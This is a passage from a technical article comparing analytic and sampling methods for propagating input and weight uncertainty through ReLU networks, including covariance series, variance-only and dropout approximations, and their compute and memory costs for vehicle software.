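where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Both rules hold for any input distribution with a finite mean and covariance. For the earlier example of a cloud that brightens two pixels equally, all four entries of S are 1, both weights are 1, and WSWᵀ gives the correct variance of 4.

The ReLU is harder, because its average output depends on the whole shape of the distribution of y. Suppose one sum is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write it as μ + σt, where t is a standard normal variable. The ReLU passes the sum on if t is above −μ/σ and returns zero otherwise, so its mean output is

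∫ (μ + σt) φ(t) dt from −μ/σ to ∞ = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal bell curve and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a. The first term is μ times the probability that the sum is positive. The second appears because tφ(t), integrated over this range, gives φ(μ/σ). A similar integral gives the variance:

(μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − (mean output)²

For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean output is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341. Without noise, the unit would output 0. Noise therefore shifts a network's average output as well as adding variance, and a single forward pass on the average image misses that shift.

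### The covariance of two ReLU outputs

The next layer needs the covariance between ReLU outputs as well as their variances. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, by Wright, Nakahira and Moura, gives it as an infinite series:

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) Dᵢ(k) Dⱼ(k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The outputs of the two units are zᵢ and zⱼ, and ρ is the correlation of the sums that enter them. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. Dᵢ(k) is σᵢᵏ times the k-th derivative of unit i's mean output with respect to μᵢ. For a ReLU the first four are

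- D(1) = σΦ(μ/σ)
- D(2) = σφ(μ/σ)
- D(3) = −μφ(μ/σ)
- D(4) = σ[(μ/σ)² − 1]φ(μ/σ)

The term for k = 1 equals the covariance before the ReLU, ρσᵢσⱼ, multiplied by both units' probabilities of being active, so a unit whose sum is almost always positive passes noise on unchanged and one whose sum is almost always negative blocks it. The later terms correct for the ReLU's bend at zero. They matter most for units whose sums often change sign, and they shrink quickly if the correlation is weak, because each contains a higher power of ρ.

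The two-unit network from earlier is a severe test of the series. Its sums are x and −x, so ρ = −1 and no term shrinks through its power of ρ. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the first four terms are −0.250, +0.080, 0 and +0.007, which add up to −0.164. We can find the exact covariance without the series. The two units are never positive together, so their product is always zero, and the covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of the network's output is then

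0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363

This is the true variance of |x|, 1 − 2/π. Four terms of the series give 0.354, an error of about 3%.

### Keeping only the variances

The digit-recognition network in Wright and colleagues' tests has 25,088 units in its first layer, so a full covariance matrix for that layer has about 630 million entries. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, avoid such large matrices by keeping only a mean and a variance for each unit. They treat the units in every layer as independent and normally distributed, so the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the inputs' variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The ReLU formulas stay the same.

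In the two-unit network, the variance-only method gives an output variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, nearly twice the true 0.363. If the last layer subtracts the units instead of adding them, the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which has a variance of 1. Squaring the weights removes the minus sign, so the method gives 0.682 again, which is now too small. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring covariance gives a conservative estimate.

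Independence is also rare inside a network. In *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, Krapf, Hagn and colleagues consider a layer with as many units as inputs and an invertible weight matrix. They prove that independent inputs guarantee independent sums only if each sum depends on a single input and no two sums depend on the same one. If the sums in the two-unit network were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, but they are never both positive.

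Gast and Roth's results are nevertheless good, probably because they train the network with the variance calculation built in. Their loss is lower when the predicted variances match the actual errors, so training can adjust the weights to compensate for missing covariances. They tested the method on optical flow, which means estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames, and assumed a small fixed noise on every input value. On one set of film sequences, their network had an average error of 4.39 pixels, against 4.58 for the ordinary version. Its average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −3.88, against −6.89 for a network that predicted uncertainty only at its last layer. The extra calculations cut the speed from 106 frames a second to 38.

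For a safety case, these results support using the variance as a trained indicator of error. They don't show that it equals the spread caused by sensor noise, and an engineer who applies the formulas to an already trained network loses the correction that training provides. The formulas also omit the covariance between outputs. The taxiing controller combines the estimates of position and heading, so calculating the variance of the steering angle requires knowing how their errors vary together, even if the variance of each is correct.

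### Replacing the network with a straight line

Linearisation is an older shortcut that does keep track of covariance. Near the mean input m, it replaces the network f with a linear function:

f(m + z) ≈ f(m) + Jz

Here z is the noise and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the network's slopes at m. Training software already computes such slopes. The output mean is then f(m), and the output covariance is JSJᵀ, by the same rule as for a weighted sum.

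The approximation is exact for a ReLU network as long as the noise never makes a unit's sum change sign. The two-unit network at x = 0 is the worst case, because both units are at their bend. A ReLU's slope is undefined there, and software usually sets it to 0. The linearised network then has a constant output of 0 and no variance, while the true mean is 0.80 and the true variance is 0.363.

| Method | Variance of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Variance of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) |
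|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.363 | 1 |
| Covariance series, one term | 0.182 | 1.182 |
| Covariance series, four terms | 0.354 | 1.009 |
| Variances only | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Linearisation at zero | 0 | 0 |

A small shift in the mean can greatly change the linearised variance. In the runway setting, a mean of x = 0.1 puts the aircraft 5 cm to one side of the centreline. The network's slope there is 1, so linearisation gives a variance of 1, while the true variance rises only from 0.363 to 0.367. A series of linearised estimates along the runway could therefore jump between no uncertainty and high uncertainty even though the aircraft has barely moved relative to the centreline.

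Linearisation gives each ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1, so the slope jumps when the mean crosses the bend. The first term of Wright and colleagues' series avoids this jump by using the average slope over the noise, Φ(μ/σ), which changes smoothly as the mean crosses the bend.

### Tests of the covariance series

Wright and colleagues first checked the series for a single pair of ReLU units. They fixed both standard deviations at 1 and the correlation at 0.5, varied both means from −5 to 5, and compared the results with numerical integration. The largest error in the covariance was 0.020 with one term and 0.00037 with four. An approximation that Wu and colleagues published in 2019 had a maximum error of 0.116, which is substantial because the covariance never exceeds 0.5 in this test. But the accuracy of the series depends on the correlation. For the two-unit network, where the correlation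 is −1, the four-term error is 0.0046, about twelve times the largest four-term error in the test.

For whole networks, the team compared the calculated moments with those from random sampling. They repeated the comparison 200 times with different inputs and noise covariances, using 75,000 noisy versions of one input each time. The ratio of sampled to calculated variance should be 1.

On a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the average ratio for the series ranged from 1.001 to 1.009 across the ten outputs. The comparison method, published by Bibi and colleagues in 2018, uses a piecewise-linear approximation of the network. Its ratios ranged from 1.38 to 1.73, so it understated the variance by 28% to 42%. On networks with random weights and four or eight layers, the ratios were 1.007 to 1.016 for the series and 1.07 to 1.22 for the comparison method.

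An estimate of variance from 75,000 samples has a typical error of about 0.5%, so sampling noise can explain much of the variation between repeats. But it can't explain why all 14 average ratios for the series are above 1, which suggests that the calculation slightly understates the variance. An error of 1% is harmless for most purposes, though it is in the unsafe direction.

The tests cover less than a safety engineer would want. They compare means and variances but not the probability of extreme outputs, and the digit network is small, with three ReLU layers. The theorem covers only functions that act on each unit separately, which excludes the pooling layers found in many image networks, because these keep the largest of several neighbouring values. The team therefore replaced pooling in the digit network with a form of weighted sum before training. Anyone with a trained network that uses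 pooling would have to rewrite each pooling layer as an equivalent sequence of weighted sums and ReLUs, which earlier work has shown to be possible, or accept an approximation like Gast and Roth's. Wright and colleagues also used the series to train Bayesian networks, where it handles weight uncertainty.

### Where the calculation assumes a normal distribution

The rules for weighted sums do not assume a particular distribution, but the ReLU formulas and the covariance series assume that the sums are normally distributed. If the noise on the image is normal, every weighted sum of pixels in the first layer is normal too. The ReLU outputs that enter the second layer are not normal, but moment propagation keeps only their mean and covariance and treats the next sums as normal.

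Wright and colleagues justify this step with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to normal. They call the justification loose and describe a proper theory of when it holds as an open problem. The approximation is probably good enough for a layer that sums hundreds of units, none of which dominates, and the 1% errors in their tests are consistent with this. It is less likely to hold for narrow layers or strongly dependent units.

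Adding one unit to the two-unit network shows how large the error can be. The new unit computes ReLU(|x| − 3), the amount by which the output exceeds its limit. The calculated mean and variance of its input, |x| − 3, are exact at −2.202 and 0.363. Putting them into the ReLU formula gives an average excess of 0.000019, but the true value is 0.00076, about 40 times as large. The weighted sums and the ReLU formula are both correct, so the whole error comes from treating |x| as normal. If the input noise were skewed or bounded, the normal assumption would already fail in the first layer.

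With one hidden layer and normal input noise, moment propagation therefore gives the exact output mean and variance, apart from any terms left out of the series. With two or more hidden layers it gives estimates, and Wright and colleagues' theorem does not bound their error.

Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, remove the remaining approximation for a single hidden layer. They work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and they replace the infinite series with a closed formula that contains only standard one- and two-dimensional normal integrals. If both sums have mean zero, their formula for the average product of two ReLU outputs reduces to

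σᵢσⱼ [ √(1 − ρ²)/(2π) + ρ(1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)) ]

Subtracting the product of the two mean outputs gives the covariance. The expression in brackets is zero for ρ = −1, as it should be for two units that are never active together. The general formula also covers other mean values, and the paper treats perfect correlation separately.

Thompson and McCrory checked the result on a network with two inputs and 12 hidden units that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells. For 40 test cells, they compared the formula with between a thousand and a million random samples. Increasing the number of samples a thousandfold reduced the difference between the formula's mean and the sampled mean by a factor of 32. If the formula is exact, so that all the error comes from sampling, the expected factor is √1000, or about 31.6. They don't claim the formula is exact for deeper networks, where it would need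 the same normal approximation as the series.

### Why the mean and variance do not settle rare failures

A normal curve with the exact mean and variance of a network's output can still greatly underestimate the probability of large outputs. The two-unit network's output has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363, and it exceeds 3 with probability 0.0027. Since 3 is 3.65 standard deviations above the mean, a normal curve with the same mean and variance gives a probability of only 0.00013, about a twentieth of the true value. It also gives a 9% probability of negative outputs, which the network can't produce.

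More accurate moments don't necessarily improve this figure. With the variance-only method's incorrect 0.682, the normal curve gives 0.0038, which is much closer to the true value because the overstated variance happens to offset a tail that is too thin. For the network that subtracts its units, the same method gives 0.00014 against a true value of 0.00135, understating the risk nearly tenfold. Validating the method on the first network alone would not reveal this error.

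An honest bound from the mean and variance alone is possible. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with variance σ² and any distance t above the mean:

P(output ≥ mean + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

With t = 2.202, the bound is 0.070. It is guaranteed if the input distribution is as stated, but it is 26 times the true probability. A tighter bound would require information beyond the mean and variance, because a distribution that takes the value 3 with probability 0.070 and the value 0.63 otherwise has the same mean and variance as |x| and reaches the limit with probability 0.070.

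Cantelli's inequality is almost useless for very small probabilities. To show that the output crosses a limit at most once in a billion cases, the limit must lie about 31,600 standard deviations from the mean, compared with six for a normal curve. The guarantee also depends on exact moments. In a deep network the moments are estimates, so the resulting bound is also an estimate. At x = 0, for example, linearisation gives a mean and variance of zero, and the inequality then implies, without justification, that the output never exceeds 3. Certified bounds for deeper networks have to carry a proven limit on the error through every layer.

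Sampling does better on this small problem because it directly counts how often the output crosses the limit. Estimating the probability of much rarer failures this way would take far more passes, so a method that calculates the whole output distribution would still be valuable.

### Calculating the whole output distribution

A probability density is a curve whose area over any range gives the probability that a value falls in that range. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) gives exact integrals for the output density of networks with leaky ReLU units. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number, 0.01 in this paper, instead of setting them to zero. The integrals run over every input and may be impossible to solve, so for practical use the paper linearises the network at the mean input.

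The linearised output is a fixed value plus a weighted sum of the input noises, where the weight qₙ is the slope of the output with respect to input n. If the noises are independent and uniform between −β and β, each contributes a rectangular density whose width depends on its weight, and convolving these densities gives the output density. The output variance is (β²/3) Σ qₙ².

Diamzon and Venturi compared the formulas with 100,000 random samples on networks with 31 inputs, 64 units per layer and up to 20 layers, trained to turn one mathematical function into another. For a linear task, the densities agreed closely even under large noise, which is unsurprising because a network that has learned a linear function well is itself nearly linear. The nonlinear task was a fairer test, and the means, variances and correlations stayed accurate. At a noise level of β = 1.5, for example, the calculated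 correlation between one pair of outputs was −0.89 and the sampled one −0.84. The error also tended to shrink with more layers. They suggest that the noise pushes different units across their bends in different ways, so the resulting errors largely cancel. The two-unit network has too few units for this, and its errors reinforce each other.

From β = 1 upwards, however, the sampled densities became slightly lopsided, with heavier tails in places than the formula gave. Most applications could ignore this, but rare failures lie in those tails. A linearised output also can't move further than β Σ|qₙ| from its central value, so the formula gives zero probability of crossing any limit beyond that distance, even if the real network's output can cross it.

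Krapf and colleagues avoid linearising at a single point. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region every unit is either on or off throughout, so the network is an ordinary linear function there. Their method, piecewise linear transformation, carries the input density through each region separately and adds up the results. For a network with one input and one output, and no region where the output is constant, the rule is

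density at y = Σ (input density at xᵢ) / |slope at xᵢ|

where the sum covers every input xᵢ that produces the output y. In the two-unit network, an output of 3 comes from x = 3 and x = −3, both with a slope of size 1. The output density at any positive y is therefore 2φ(y), and the area beyond 3 is exactly 0.0027. With more inputs, a whole set of points in a region can lead to the same output, so the rule needs an integral over that set.

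These integrals have no closed form for most input distributions, so Krapf and colleagues cut the input space into small cells, treat the input density as constant in each, and assign each cell's probability to an output bin. They prove that the result converges to the true distribution as the cells and bins shrink. Unlike moment propagation, the method works for any shape of input noise and preserves all dependence between units. But the proof doesn't readily give a numerical bound on the error for a particular grid, so the result an engineer gets is still an estimate.

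They compared the method with a sampled reference on 13 small public datasets, after replacing some of the most important input values with probability distributions. Their main measure is zero for identical densities and 2 for densities that don't overlap. Piecewise linear transformation scored between 0.01 and 0.30, and Gast and Roth's variance-only method between 0.52 and 1.86. The gap probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by ignoring covariance, because the test inputs were often not normal, which also violates the variance-only method's assumptions, and the networks were trained in the ordinary way, without the variance calculation. The scores also call for caution because four of the distances published for a third method, which estimates the output from a few selected input points, exceed 2, and one is 22.9. True densities can't be more than 2 apart on this measure, so the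 numerical comparison must have gone wrong in at least those cases.

The main obstacle to using this method in vehicles is the number of uncertain inputs. Cutting every edge of a cell into ten pieces produces 100 smaller cells when there are two uncertain inputs, and ten billion when there are ten. Even the deliberately tiny runway network described earlier, with its 128 input pixels, would need 10¹²⁸ cells. The method could suit a network that reads a few sensor values, such as speed, heading and wind, but it can't handle independent noise on every pixel of a camera image.

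## Estimating weight uncertainty in one pass, and what it saves

Monte Carlo dropout needs many forward passes because it draws its masks at random. But the masks follow a simple, known distribution, so engineers can instead calculate the resulting mean and variance layer by layer. This is moment propagation, but with uncertainty entering at every layer that uses dropout, even if the input is exact.

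### Dropout noise in a single unit

For example, a unit might add three weighted inputs with values 1, 2 and −1. Dropout removes each input with probability one half and doubles the ones it keeps. The eight equally likely masks give sums of −2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 6.

There is no need to list the masks. A contribution c becomes either 0 or 2c with equal probability, so it has mean c and variance c². The masks are independent, so the variances add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. For any dropout rate p, and an input that already has mean μ and variance V, the variance after dropout and rescaling is

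V + (μ² + V) p/(1 − p)

and the mean is still μ. A unit with twenty inputs has more than a million possible masks, but the formula needs only twenty terms.

The calculation is exact until the sum enters a ReLU. Over the eight masks, the ReLU's output has a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 4.44. If we treat the sum as normally distributed, the formulas give 2.29 and 4.10. Linearisation gives 2 and 6.

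Where the calculation is exact, it gives the value that sampled dropout would approach as the number of passes grows, so any error in dropout's assumptions remains. In the earlier example of a network that learns the average of noisy measurements, the calculated spread doesn't shrink with more data either. A one-pass method removes the error from using too few passes, but it doesn't show whether dropout's distribution resembles the posterior.

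### Variance propagation and the Boston Housing test

In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) propagate dropout noise through the network as physicists propagate measurement error. For small networks, they carry a full covariance matrix through each layer and linearise the ReLU. They take the mean from an ordinary forward pass, without correcting it for the noise.

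Their most useful test of computing time uses Boston Housing, a small dataset of house prices. They used the result of 10,000 dropout passes as the reference and measured how close each method came to it. The analytic calculation took about as long as 175 passes, so it saved time only for engineers who would otherwise run more than that. Its standard deviation was more accurate than sampling gave with even 500 passes. For normally distributed outputs, 500 passes leave a typical error of about 3% in the standard deviation, so the analytic value was probably within a few per cent of the reference. For the mean, sampling was more accurate above 100 passes.

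In the paper's headline timings on nine small datasets, the analytic method took 0.06 seconds and dropout took between 3.3 and 5.1 seconds. The analytic method was more than 50 times faster, but dropout was timed over 10,000 passes, and few engineers would run so many. With twenty passes, sampling would have been faster on Boston Housing, though noisier.

The two methods had similar test log-likelihoods (higher is better) on most of the nine datasets. The largest difference was on the naval propulsion data, where dropout scored 4.36 and the analytic method 3.64. Postels and colleagues suggest that the network fits these data so closely that the assumption of a normal output distribution may fail.

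### Dropping the covariances

For images, the full covariance matrix is too large, so Postels and colleagues keep only the variances. They argue that a convolutional layer creates covariances only between nearby units, because each unit takes input from a small neighbourhood of the image, and that the ReLUs remove much of the variance anyway.

One test of this shortcut used Bayesian SegNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. In a version with dropout in the central layers, far from the output, the shortcut highlighted the same regions as 50 dropout passes, mostly the edges of objects, but its variances were far too small. The average absolute difference between the two variances was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. If the shortcut's variance was lower at every pixel, it averaged only about 6% of the sampled variance, making the standard deviation about a quarter of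 the right size.

Covariances can matter this much even if each one is small. A convolutional unit with a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels sums 576 inputs. If they all have the same variance and weight, and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the true variance of the sum is 1 + 575 × 0.01 = 6.75 times the shortcut's value. Weights of mixed sign can reduce this underestimate or turn it into an overestimate.

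Postels and colleagues also ranked the pixels by uncertainty and found that the share of mislabelled pixels rose in much the same way for both methods. They take this as a sign of similar calibration, but a ranking can't show that, because dividing every standard deviation by four would make the error bars a quarter as wide without changing the ranking. An engineer could use the shortcut to find the least certain parts of an image, but would have to rescale its output using held-out data before treating it as a margin of error.

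The shortcut works much better when dropout acts only just before the last weighted sum, because the masks are independent and the variance of each sum is therefore exact. The team put dropout in that position in a second experiment, which estimated distance from a single camera image, and found much closer agreement. The remaining difference came from the sigmoid function after the last layer. But this design also makes sampling faster, because the software can compute everything before the first dropout layer once and repeat only the rest. Postels and colleagues did this in their timing comparisons on SegNet.

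### Single-shot dropout

*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2020) also ignores covariances, but updates the mean as well as the variance at each ReLU. Brach works at Elektrobit Automotive, a supplier of vehicle software. The paper presents the method as fast enough for real-time use. On Boston Housing, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 2.51 seconds for MC dropout.

This comparison also uses 10,000 passes. If dropout's running time is proportional to the number of passes, it can complete about 160 passes on Boston Housing in the 0.04 seconds the analytic method takes. On the largest dataset, which describes protein structures, the same calculation gives only 16. The number of passes at which the analytic method starts to save time varied tenfold between datasets, even though the networks were similar. Fixed overheads probably explain much of this, since the analytic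 method took between 0.04 and 0.05 seconds regardless of the number of examples.

A follow-up paper, *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2023), extended the method to image classifiers. These often contain max-pooling layers, so the method needs the mean and variance of the largest of several normal variables. A simple formula exists for two variables but not for four, so the method applies it to the first two, treats their maximum as normal, applies the formula to that maximum and the third variable, and so on. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

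To test the single-shot method, the team trained a small classifier on five of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10, then used the entropy of each prediction to recognise images from the other five. About 20 dropout passes did as well as the single-shot method, and about 30 did slightly better. In a separate test on all ten classes, the single-shot method classified 74.6% of images correctly, compared with 74.7% for 50 dropout passes and 71.7% for the network with dropout switched off.

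Brach and his co-authors ignore covariances on the grounds that dropout makes them small in deeper layers. The SegNet result shows that this isn't safe to assume for every network, but the two findings are compatible. Brach's classifier used dropout after every pooling layer, and fresh independent noise at each stage makes the variances larger relative to the covariances. The CIFAR-10 test also depended on ranking images by entropy, which, as with SegNet, can work even if the variances are the wrong size.

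### A few shared patterns of variation

A compromise between keeping all covariances and keeping none is to store a few patterns in which the units vary together. Ahle, Karimi and Tang (2023), in *Favour*, approximate the covariance matrix as

S ≈ D + UUᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix and U has a small number r of columns. Each column of U describes one shared pattern. For the cloud that brightens two pixels equally, a single column (1, 1) reproduces the covariance matrix exactly and D is zero.

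Dropout produces many more patterns. When a mask removes a unit, each unit in the next layer shifts in proportion to the weight connecting it to the removed unit. A layer with 1,000 randomly dropped units creates up to 1,000 patterns, each with its own independent random factor. With r = 2, the approximation keeps roughly the two strongest. The remaining variance goes into D, which gives each unit about the right variance but treats the remainder as independent between units. The approximation is therefore good if a few patterns dominate the covariance, but poor if it is spread over hundreds.

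Ahle and colleagues at Meta designed the method because they judged that carrying the full matrix is slower than sampling, and that keeping only the variances is too crude to outperform sampling. They report that their method takes as much computation as two or three passes and matches the quality of 10 to 100 sampling passes.

The published comparison by Ahle and colleagues, which used similar amounts of computation for both methods, is less favourable to the analytic method. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested whether uncertainty could separate digits from pictures of clothing. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 50 means guessing. When uncertainty was measured by disagreement between predictions, sampled dropout scored higher at all three dropout rates: 85.1 against 82.8 at 10%, 90.9 against 88.9 at 25%, and 83.2 against 76.8 at 50%. When it was measured by Mahalanobis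 distance, which is distance relative to the covariance, the analytic method scored higher at the 50% rate, with 94.5 against 89.2. Ahle and colleagues describe the overall performance as similar and say they would have liked an advantage when very little computation is available.

### Training with uncertain weights

A network can also learn a separate normal distribution for every weight, with its own mean and variance. If a weight w and its input x are independent, their product has variance

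Var(wx) = w̄² Var(x) + Var(w) (x̄² + Var(x))

where bars denote means. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, applied to an input of exactly 2, contributes a variance of 0.04. If the input also has a variance of 1, the total is 1.05.

Training such a network by variational inference requires its average fit to the data over the weight distributions. The usual method estimates this average by drawing random weights at each training step. Deterministic variational inference (Wu et al., 2019) calculates it by propagating means and covariances through the network. Assuming normally distributed sums, this approximates the result of sampling with infinitely many draws.

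Wright and colleagues used their covariance series to make this calculation more accurate. In *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, they compare three ways of training the same small network on nine regression datasets: their own version, Wu's version, and sampling with ten draws per step. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units. These are five of the nine results, given as test log-likelihoods:

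| Dataset | Covariance series | Wu's approximation | Ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.31 | −2.33 | −2.40 |
| Yacht resistance | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Power plant | −2.82 | −2.82 | −2.82 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | 5.81 | 5.73 | 5.92 |

Sampling did better than the covariance series on two of the nine datasets, robot arm and naval propulsion, tied on one, and did worse on six. Its lead on the naval data is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, but its lead on the robot-arm data is three times that variation. Each score is the best that the method reached on the test data during training, so all the scores look somewhat better than they would in use.

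The covariance series is far more accurate than Wu's cruder approximation for a single pair of units, but it improved the results only a little. Wright and colleagues suggest that the results may be limited because all three methods treat the weights as independent. A more accurate covariance therefore does not necessarily give a better uncertainty estimate. Once the covariance calculation is accurate enough, most of the remaining error comes from the distribution over the weights.

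### Linearised and last-layer methods

Another group of methods starts from an ordinary trained network. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance matrix C comes from the curvature of the training loss: if a small change to a weight makes the fit much worse, the data determine that weight closely and its variance is small. Linearising the network with respect to its weights then gives an output variance of

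g(x)ᵀ C g(x)

where g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The difficulty is the size of C. For the taxiing network with two million parameters, it would have four trillion entries and fill about 16 terabytes.

Last-layer methods avoid this problem by treating only the final weighted sum as uncertain. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the last layer receives for an image x. If the final weights have a normal prior with variance v and the training targets have normal noise with variance s², the posterior is exactly normal, with covariance

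C = (HᵀH/s² + I/v)⁻¹

Each row of H is h(x) for one training image, and I is the identity matrix. The output variance is h(x)ᵀ C h(x). With 500 numbers entering the last layer, C takes up one megabyte, and the extra calculation is small compared with the forward pass.

This estimate shrinks at the right speed as data accumulate, whereas one from dropout with a fixed rate does not. For the network that learns an average, h(x) is always 1 and C is a single number. If the prior is wide, the output's standard deviation is correct whether the network has learned from a hundred measurements or a million.

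This accuracy applies only to the last layer. The method treats the earlier layers as certain, so two images that produce the same h(x) get the same variance. If those layers fail to distinguish wet, reflective concrete from the dry runway in the training set, the variance will be no higher for the wet concrete. Wright and colleagues suggest combining their covariance series with the Laplace approximation, but leave this for future work.

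### Operations and memory

For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, one forward pass takes about n² multiplications, so s sampling passes take about sn². Carrying a full covariance matrix through the same layer takes on the order of n³, so it saves no computation when s is well below n. For n = 1,000, fifty passes take 50 million multiplications and the covariance matrix takes about a billion. For the 50-unit networks in the small regression tests, the break-even point by this rule is about 50 passes. Postels and colleagues measured 175, so the rule is useful for comparing network sizes but not for predicting running times.

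In image networks, memory runs out before computing time does. A layer might output 64 channels of 128×128 values, or about a million numbers, which take 4.2 megabytes at four bytes each. Their covariance matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries and takes 4.4 terabytes. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that still takes 2.2 terabytes.

| Method | Multiplications for a fully connected layer of width n | Memory for the 64×128×128 layer |
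|---|---|---|
| s dropout passes, one after another | about sn² | 4.2 MB for the current pass |
| Mean and full covariance | on the order of n³ | 4.4 TB |
| Mean and variances only | about 2n² | 8.4 MB |
| Mean, variances and two shared patterns | several times n² | 16.8 MB |

Keeping only the variances roughly doubles the multiplications, because the software multiplies the means by the weights and the variances by the squared weights. The ReLU formulas add more work. Gast and Roth's optical-flow network used this approach and ran about 2.8 times slower than the ordinary version. Because the single pass is slower than an ordinary one, replacing five or ten dropout passes with it makes the computation less than five or ten times faster.

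Transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of pieces called tokens, face the same limit on memory. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) therefore keeps only variances. It estimates that storing the covariances would take between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the memory of an ordinary forward pass, depending on whether those between tokens are included.

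### Running time on small computers

A vehicle that processes 30 images a second has 33 milliseconds for each one. If one pass takes 5 milliseconds, six passes fit. Fifty passes would take a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* argues that Bayesian networks need too many passes to run on embedded computers, the small dedicated processors inside devices.

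The most relevant measurements come from the same research, in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025). Its method treats both weights and unit outputs as normally distributed and carries their means and variances through the network in one pass. The software then compiles this calculation for embedded ARM processors. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 3,900 times for small batches, which matter most for a vehicle that has to react to each image as it arrives.

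The change in mathematics alone can't explain that figure. Replacing 100 passes with one reduces computation by at most a factor of 100, even if the new pass needs no more computation than an old one. The rest must come from more efficient code, or the sampling baseline must have used thousands of passes. A team that already runs well-optimised code should expect a smaller gain.

There is much less evidence from actual vehicle computers. The small regression tests measured whole datasets, Wright and colleagues used a desktop graphics card, and none of the papers by Postels, Brach or Ahle and their co-authors reports energy use. A team choosing between methods would have to measure them on its own hardware, one image at a time, recording the longest running time, the peak memory and the energy per image. Average speed on large batches is a poor substitute because a single image may not keep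 a graphics processor as busy.

The same idle capacity can keep sampling time from growing in proportion to the number of passes. Software can run several copies of one image through the network together, each with its own dropout mask, using a single set of weights in memory. Until the processor is fully occupied, eight copies may take little longer than one.

Ensembles also run well in parallel. Five networks on five processors take about as long as one, since the ensemble finishes when its slowest network does. However, the ensemble needs more hardware and energy. Five copies of a two-million-parameter network need 40 megabytes for their weights instead of 8, and they do five times as much arithmetic. A large drone or a car may have enough memory and power for this, but a small battery-powered drone may not.

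### Multilevel Monte Carlo dropout

If sampling is unavoidable, one might try to extract more information from each pass. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a technique from the simulation of physical systems. In the original technique, engineers run many simulations on a coarse grid, which take little compute, and a few on a fine grid, which take much more. The coarse results are biased, and engineers correct the bias using the average difference between the coarse and fine results.

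Pim and Pryer replace the grids with different numbers of dropout passes, such as 4, 8 and 16. They average many four-pass estimates, then correct the result by adding the average difference between eight-pass and four-pass estimates and the average difference between sixteen-pass and eight-pass estimates. The two estimates in each difference share dropout masks, which makes the difference less noisy. They claim that this method is more accurate than ordinary dropout for the same amount of computation.

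The claim is doubtful because, as Pim and Pryer themselves point out, a four-pass average is noisier than a sixteen-pass average but not biased. The corrections therefore have an expected value of zero and only add noise.

A general argument also shows that the multilevel estimate of the mean has no advantage over the ordinary average. The multilevel estimate is a weighted average of the individual results, with weights that add up to 1. For independent results with equal variance, the smallest possible error comes from equal weights, which give the ordinary average. For 1,000 passes on levels of 4, 8 and 16, Pim and Pryer recommend about 83, 42 and 21 repetitions. With those numbers, their formula gives an error variance of 0.009 times the variance of a single pass, compared with 0.001 for the ordinary average of 1,000 passes. Multilevel estimates of the variance have no advantage either,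 because no estimator that is unbiased for every distribution has a smaller error than the ordinary sample variance of the same passes.

The paper's experiments don't contradict this. They use small networks that solve physics equations, and the tests with a fixed amount of computation compare multilevel schemes with one another, not with a plain average. In one experiment, dropout's mean matched the known answer after 10,000 passes, but its standard deviation still differed from the known value, which illustrates a kind of error that extra passes can't fix.

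The multilevel idea could help if the lower levels needed less computation, for example if most passes used a small network and a large one supplied corrections. Pim and Pryer mention a hierarchy of network resolutions as a possibility but do not develop it.

### Fixed execution time and repeatable output

In certified software, an uncertainty estimate has to arrive on time even in the worst case. Engineers assign each task a time slot and have to show that it never overruns. One-pass methods and dropout with a fixed number of passes both suit this because they do the same sequence of calculations for every image. A scheme that keeps sampling until the estimate settles is harder to certify, because difficult images take longer, and those may be the ones where the vehicle most needs a quick answer. It needs an upper limit on the number of passes, and engineers have to base the safety argument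 on the accuracy at that limit.

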